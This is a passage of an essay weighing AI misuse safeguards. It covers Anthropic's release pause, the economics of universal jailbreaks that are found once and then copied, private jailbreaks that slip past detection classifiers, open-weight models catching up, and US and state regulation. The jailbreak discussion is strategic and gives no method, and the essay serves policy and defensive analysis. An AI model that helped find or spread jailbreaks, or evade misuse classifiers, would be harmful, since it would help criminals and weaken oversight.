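Amodei's statement, as Johnson quotes it, doesn't include a test result or a pass mark. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself when the pause ends, so nobody outside the company can verify it. It also notes that Anthropic's newest products shipped on schedule before the company went public. Anthropic did disclose the training delay in its October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Outsiders will have better evidence about the release pause when the next model launches,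 if Anthropic publishes results for the old and new classifiers against the same attackers.

### Is slow and costly enough?

All these decisions depend on the assumption that safeguards can be useful without being unbreakable. On this view, safeguards work if they make crime slow, expensive and likely to be noticed. Many offenders will then give up or choose something easier, and the developer can catch some of the rest and fix the gaps they used.

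The objection is that someone has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If an expert spends 200 hours on one and posts it, the next user may need five minutes. Red-team hours measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but almost everyone else only has to copy it. Expected successes then rise from 4.1 a year, the table's figure with safeguards, to 14, its figure without them.

How much this matters depends on how long the jailbreak works. As a rough estimate, if the success rates stay the same but the crime takes hours instead of weeks, a jailbreak that works for three days adds about 0.08 crimes, and one that works for a month adds about 0.8. But if news of the jailbreak attracts twenty times as many attempts as usual, those three days produce about 2.3 successful crimes, more than half the number the safeguards would normally let through in a year.

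A finished exploit also keeps working after the safeguard is repaired, until the software's maker fixes the flaw and customers install the update. The argument for releasing a model because its safeguards make misuse slow and costly is therefore considerably weaker for exploits than for long attacks that need the model at every step.

But the developer can also read a public jailbreak, and can usually block it within days. One that a small group keeps private may last much longer, especially if it doesn't trigger the classifiers that would normally alert the developer. I expect private jailbreaks to matter more for the most serious crimes, although the objection is usually about public ones.

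thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The dispute is partly about whether that will last. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts Amodei's view that careful engineering and moderate caution can keep the risks of much stronger models acceptably small.

### The open-weight argument

As open-weight models improve, blocking a request on a hosted model does less to stop criminals and mostly inconveniences honest users. This argument is weaker the further open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

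Estimates of the gap between frontier and open-weight models are rough. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable guide, but it is one executive's estimate of general ability, and the gap in writing exploits could be larger or smaller.

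If the estimate holds for exploits, open-weight models should match what Fable 5 could do in June 2026 sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. The safeguards on Fable 5 would then have given defenders six months to a year of extra time.

Delaying criminals by months may be enough to make safeguards worthwhile. In a talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, Xander Davies of UK AISI stressed the importance of keeping a gap between defensive and malicious uses of AI. Defenders who get a strong model first can find and fix flaws before criminals have anything comparable. The delay helps less if defenders don't use it, or if the safeguards also keep the model from most defenders.

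Criminals' behaviour also suggests that hosted models are still worth protecting. Some stole API keys to use these models, which they would have been unlikely to do if a free open-weight model had served them equally well. But Anthropic's reports can't show how many others switched to open-weight models, because Anthropic doesn't see their activity there.

The open-weight argument is therefore a better reason to keep revising the list of blocked requests than to drop safeguards altogether. Anthropic's rule for vulnerability searches already implies that the list will need continued revision.

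### What governments require

In the United States, the law mostly requires developers to explain their decisions. It doesn't set a level of resistance that safeguards must reach.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for sharing frontier models with the government before public release. Early access lets government experts test the safeguards, but companies can decline to take part. The government can still intervene forcefully in other ways, as it did ten days later when it imposed export controls on Fable 5.

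California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Anthropic, which supported the law, says the law gives developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. The company's framework under the law includes its cyber risk tiers, so it can't drop them without the public knowing. But because the law focuses on catastrophic risks, it may not cover a jailbreak useful for ordinary extortion.

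New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November.

Amodei wants Congress to go further and require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. This would reduce developers' freedom to choose their own examiners. Congress or an agency would then have to decide how many hours of expert attack a model's safeguards must withstand before the public can use it, which tasks the attackers should attempt, and what access they should have. Companies now make these decisions themselves.
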